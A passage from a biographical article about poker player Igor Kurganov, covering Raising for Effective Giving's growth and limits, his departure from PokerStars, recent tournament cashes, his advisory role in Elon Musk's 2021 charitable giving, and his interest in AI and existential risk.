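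In November 2015 Dickens thought REG could make good use of about another $100,000 but might see rapidly diminishing returns once it had roughly doubled in size. REG told Dickens that about 70 per cent of high-earning players had heard of it, though many knew it only slightly. After that winter's fundraising season, Dickens withdrew the funding estimate for lack of up-to-date information.

The forecast was half right. The amount REG raised far more than doubled, because a few rich players gave more and matched other people's gifts. But in its plans for 2018, EAF described significant further growth in poker as "intractable", since extra work no longer brought in much more money. A charity can therefore raise an average of $75 for each dollar it spends and still raise little more by spending another.

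REG planned to grow by expanding into other industries, starting with daily fantasy sports, in which people pay to enter contests based on the performance of real athletes. Dickens thought there was probably nothing special about poker players and expected fantasy players to respond about as well. The reader who had described poker players as minor celebrities disagreed, because high earners in fantasy sports seemed to be private people with little contact with the wider world. New York had also just declared the contests illegal gambling.

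Attempts to extend the model to fantasy sports, e-sports, corporate responsibility, and consulting and finance achieved little. EAF concluded in 2017 that the poker model was hard to apply elsewhere, and listed among the year's mistakes that it could have reached this conclusion a few months earlier. It does not say why the attempts failed. A shortage of rich people who know each other and are used to thinking in expected value could explain the failure in fantasy sports, but not in finance, which has plenty of them. REG may have worked in poker mainly because its founders were already well known there.

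In 2018 EAF spent about 100 hours approaching people in the blockchain business and about 100 approaching German philanthropists, but neither effort produced a major donation. By then it wanted to concentrate instead on research into the worst outcomes that advanced AI might cause, especially suffering on a vast scale. It considered this work more neglected and better suited to its staff. It thought the cause was a poor fit for fundraising outside the effective altruism movement, and noted that the movement was no longer as short of money as before. EAF decided to keep REG going for its most important donors but not to expand it.

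### REG and the Double Up Drive in 2026

REG has probably closed. The EA Forum's entry *Effective Altruism Foundation*, last edited in July 2026, lists REG among EAF's projects and describes EAF as no longer active as of 2025. The forum's entry on REG describes it in the present tense, but dates from January 2022. It is unclear when REG stopped raising money.

Double Up Drive, a separate American charity, has continued to operate since its former partner closed. It had raised over $18 million by late 2021, when it teamed up with The Life You Can Save, which also promotes effective giving. Double Up Drive now puts the total since 2014 at $29,887,133, which counts everything given through the drives, including any money donors would have given anyway. The 2025 drive raised $1,153,848 for ten charities, about a fifth of what the 2018 drive raised. In September 2026 the charity was inviting donors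 to sign up for news of the next drive.

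## Work after leaving PokerStars in 2019

Card Player reported on 14 November 2019 that Kurganov and Boeree had parted ways with PokerStars, which left open who had ended the arrangement. In a later article about the site's break with Chris Moneymaker, the winner of the 2003 Main Event, the magazine wrote that their contracts had been "terminated".

The later article treats all these exits as part of a long-running cut in the number of professionals PokerStars sponsored. Negreanu had left six months before Kurganov, after 12 years with the site. PokerStars had turned to streamers, players who broadcast their own games online. The reason was probably commercial, since viewers can join a streamer's games for a few dollars, while hardly any of the site's customers will ever enter a $100,000 tournament.

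Kurganov announced on Twitter that he was leaving PokerStars. It is unclear whether he wanted to stay. If PokerStars ended the contract, he did not leave as part of a planned career change, though he may have been ready to go anyway. Leaving freed him from promoting poker, the kind of advertising Colman had objected to in 2014.

### Tournaments since 2019

Kurganov still plays, but not often. Card Player lists these as his five most recent cashes:

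| Date | Event | Buy-in | Place | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | World Poker Tour (WPT) World Championship | $10,400 | 31st | $119,300 |
| December 2023 | WPT World Championship | $10,400 | 48th | $111,300 |
| December 2024 | WPT Alpha 8 | $25,800 | 8th | $94,350 |
| December 2024 | WPT World Championship | $10,400 | 144th | $29,500 |
| August 2025 | National Heads-Up Poker Championship | $25,000 | 8th | $75,000 |

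The five prizes total $429,450, about 2.3 per cent of his recorded winnings. One buy-in for each event comes to $82,000, leaving $347,450 before deducting any rebuys or entry fees for tournaments in which he won nothing. His other 84 cashes came between January 2010 and December 2022, six or seven a year, compared with about two a year from then until August 2025.

It is harder to tell when he cut back. Card Player's profile details only a player's latest and largest prizes, so it would omit smaller ones from late 2019 to late 2022. The pandemic also stopped most live tournaments in 2020, so a gap that year would not prove that he had chosen to play less. As late as June 2021, the magazine ran an item in which Kurganov and two others discussed the tournament trail.

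The WPT World Championship, at the Wynn casino in Las Vegas, is the one event Kurganov has made a point of attending. PokerNews' *Would Elon Musk Make a Good Poker Player?*, an interview from the 2024 event, reports that only he and Michael Gathy had won money in all three editions. That result is good but not astonishing. If one player in eight won money each year and the years were independent, an average player would have a 1 in 512 chance of cashing three times in a row, so about two out of 1,000 average players who entered every time would do it by luck. A strong player would have a better chance.

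### Elon Musk's charitable giving

In November 2021 Elon Musk gave away more than five million Tesla shares, worth $5.7 billion, in ten days. A regulatory filing disclosed the gift in February 2022, and Bloomberg News then reported that Musk had recently enlisted Kurganov to keep in contact with grantees and consider their proposals.

According to Bloomberg, almost all the recipients of Musk's recent large gifts had dealt mainly with Kurganov. They included the city of Brownsville and the local schools, near SpaceX's launch site in South Texas, as well as a $100 million competition for removing carbon from the air and two Covid-19 researchers. Neither Kurganov nor Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, responded to Bloomberg.

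Later descriptions make the job sound bigger. The notes to TRIGGERnometry's 2024 podcast interview with Kurganov, *Will AI Destroy The World?*, call him a key figure in Musk's inner circle whom Musk asked to "facilitate the giving away" of the $5.7 billion. PokerNews describes him as "reportedly instrumental in managing" the shares.

Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reports that the $5.7 billion in shares went to Musk's own foundation, which held $9.4 billion at the end of 2021. The foundation gave about $160 million to nonprofits that year, equal to 1.7 per cent of its year-end holdings. More than two-thirds of this went to St Jude Children's Research Hospital ($55 million) and the X Prize Foundation, which runs the carbon competition ($54 million). The $5.7 billion was legally available for charity, but most of it had not reached any working charity by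 the end of 2021, so Kurganov cannot have handed it out that year.

#### Who decided what

Musk had reasons for making the gift that did not involve Kurganov. He had written that he would pay more than $11 billion in tax for 2021, and a large donation would reduce the bill. In the weeks before the gift, he had also offered to sell Tesla shares if the United Nations' World Food Programme could show exactly how $6 billion would solve world hunger. Bloomberg's report shows that Musk had brought in Kurganov by the time the gift became known, but not that Kurganov suggested the gift or its size.

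Kurganov's reported work was with the organisations that received or wanted grants. How much influence someone who reads proposals has depends on whether the donor usually accepts their recommendations or has already chosen. Al-Sibai wrote in *Elon Musk Hired A Professional Gambler to Manage His Philanthropic Donations* that it was not known how much Kurganov influenced Musk's decisions. Accounts differ on how long he did this work. Al-Sibai wrote that he had been heavily involved for the previous couple of years, while TRIGGERnometry dates the work to 2021 and 2022.

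Musk's grants look little like REG's. Alixandra Barasch, a marketing professor at New York University who has studied effective altruism, told Bloomberg that they did not yet show the movement's influence. Musk had given Brownsville $10 million to revive its downtown, and the money had so far gone to lighting, murals and a grant programme for property owners. Barasch said that murals "don't do that much good" by the movement's measures. She thought the $20 million for schools in the surrounding county, the $5 million for the online teaching charity Khan Academy and the carbon competition also fit those measures poorly.

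At the 50 cents per child that Kurganov cited in his 2014 reply to Colman, $10 million would pay to treat 20 million children for worms. Deworming charities might not have been able to spend an extra $10 million at that price, but a donor following REG's reasoning would have needed a strong argument for choosing downtown Brownsville instead.

The simplest explanation is that Musk had promised much of this money for his own reasons, and that Kurganov's job was partly to make sure it was spent well. Fortune describes the gifts around Brownsville as Musk following through on promises. Kurganov may also have argued unsuccessfully for other grants, or rated these grants more highly than Barasch did. The list of recipients is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

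The job would appeal to someone who thought in expected value. REG's counterfactual total for 2018, one of its best years, was $5.2 million. Musk's foundation gave so much in 2021 that an adviser could have matched that total by moving just over 3 per cent of its giving from ordinary charities to very effective ones. The amounts were also likely to grow. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year, or $285 million on assets of $5.7 billion. An adviser might reasonably have preferred a small chance of influencing sums like these to near-certain success with a much smaller charity.

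#### The end of the arrangement

Kurganov's role in Musk's charitable work ended in 2022, according to TRIGGERnometry. In July of that year, The Wall Street Journal reported on a fight within Musk's inner circle over his fortune, in an article that also covered Kurganov's role. PokerNews calls him a former aide who advised Musk "briefly" and doesn't say why the role ended.

In the December 2024 PokerNews interview, Kurganov called Musk the most capable entrepreneur of the century and welcomed his upcoming role in the American government. He said much less about how they had worked together. The two seldom talked about poker, and Kurganov doubted that Musk would be good at it, asking, "What's his incentive to play, right?"

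Kurganov said he wanted to play the American professional Phil Hellmuth and that Musk "was around as well", but Hellmuth decided against it. PokerNews, however, introduces the story as the time Kurganov nearly played Musk for a million Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency.

### Existential risk and artificial intelligence

Kurganov was interested in existential risk before he worked for Musk. In June 2017, he told the website PokerStrategy that he was particularly interested in supporting organisations that research such risks. REG was already funding two institutes in the field. His 2014 reply to Colman had focused on a different cause, the health and schooling of children in poor countries.

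Expected-value reasoning can lead a donor from funding bed nets to funding work that reduces the risk of human extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering that risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, even without counting anyone born later. If a bed-net charity saves a life for $5,000, saving 8,000 costs $40 million. A donor who could achieve the same reduction in extinction risk for less than $40 million would do more good by funding that instead.

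The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which is invented here and would be a guess in practice. If a research grant lowers the risk by only one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average and is worth $40,000 by the same measure. Two careful people could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. Some people also refuse to base their giving on very small probabilities, whatever the average, because such a grant will most likely change nothing.

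Kurganov discussed the subject at length with Dan Cates, an American poker professional, on a podcast listed on Chartable. The episode has a four-minute chapter on preventing existential risks, a longer one on "Rogue AI", and about six minutes on working with Musk. Another chapter is titled "Ai Made Me Quit Poker - Changing the Game to Keep it Human".

That title could explain Kurganov's change of career in two ways. He may have left poker because he thought the dangers of AI were more important to work on, or he may have meant that computers had spoiled the game. Professionals now study with solvers, programs that calculate nearly unbeatable strategies, and a player who has learned enough of their output relies less on reading opponents. Kurganov had named putting himself in his opponents' shoes as one of his two strengths, so he stood to lose some of his advantage. The second half of the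 title, about keeping the game human, fits the second explanation better, although both could be true.

The wording may also be the podcast's rather than Kurganov's. "Quit" is too strong in any case, because he has entered the same championship in three successive Decembers. And if PokerStars ended his contract to make room for streamers, AI doesn't explain why he left PokerStars.

By 2024 Kurganov was speaking about AI to audiences outside poker. TRIGGERnometry, hosted by the comedians Konstantin Kisin and Francis Foster, released an hour-long interview with him in January of that year. PokerNews reported in December that he had focused on philanthropy and AI since cutting back on poker. Neither description mentions a research post or an organisation of his own in the field, and he seems to have contributed as a donor, adviser and speaker.

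### Other roles

Bloomberg's 2022 report also named Kurganov as an adviser to the Forethought Foundation, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. It is unclear how much advice he gave or whether the role continued. Some biographies call him an angel investor but do not name any companies.

High Impact Athletes, which encourages sportspeople to give to effective charities, lists Kurganov as one of its athletes. Its undated profile of him may be several years old, since it gives him seven World Series of Poker cashes and Card Player now lists 15. The profile describes him as a co-founder of REG and mentions no later post. It is unclear what positions, if any, he holds in 2026.
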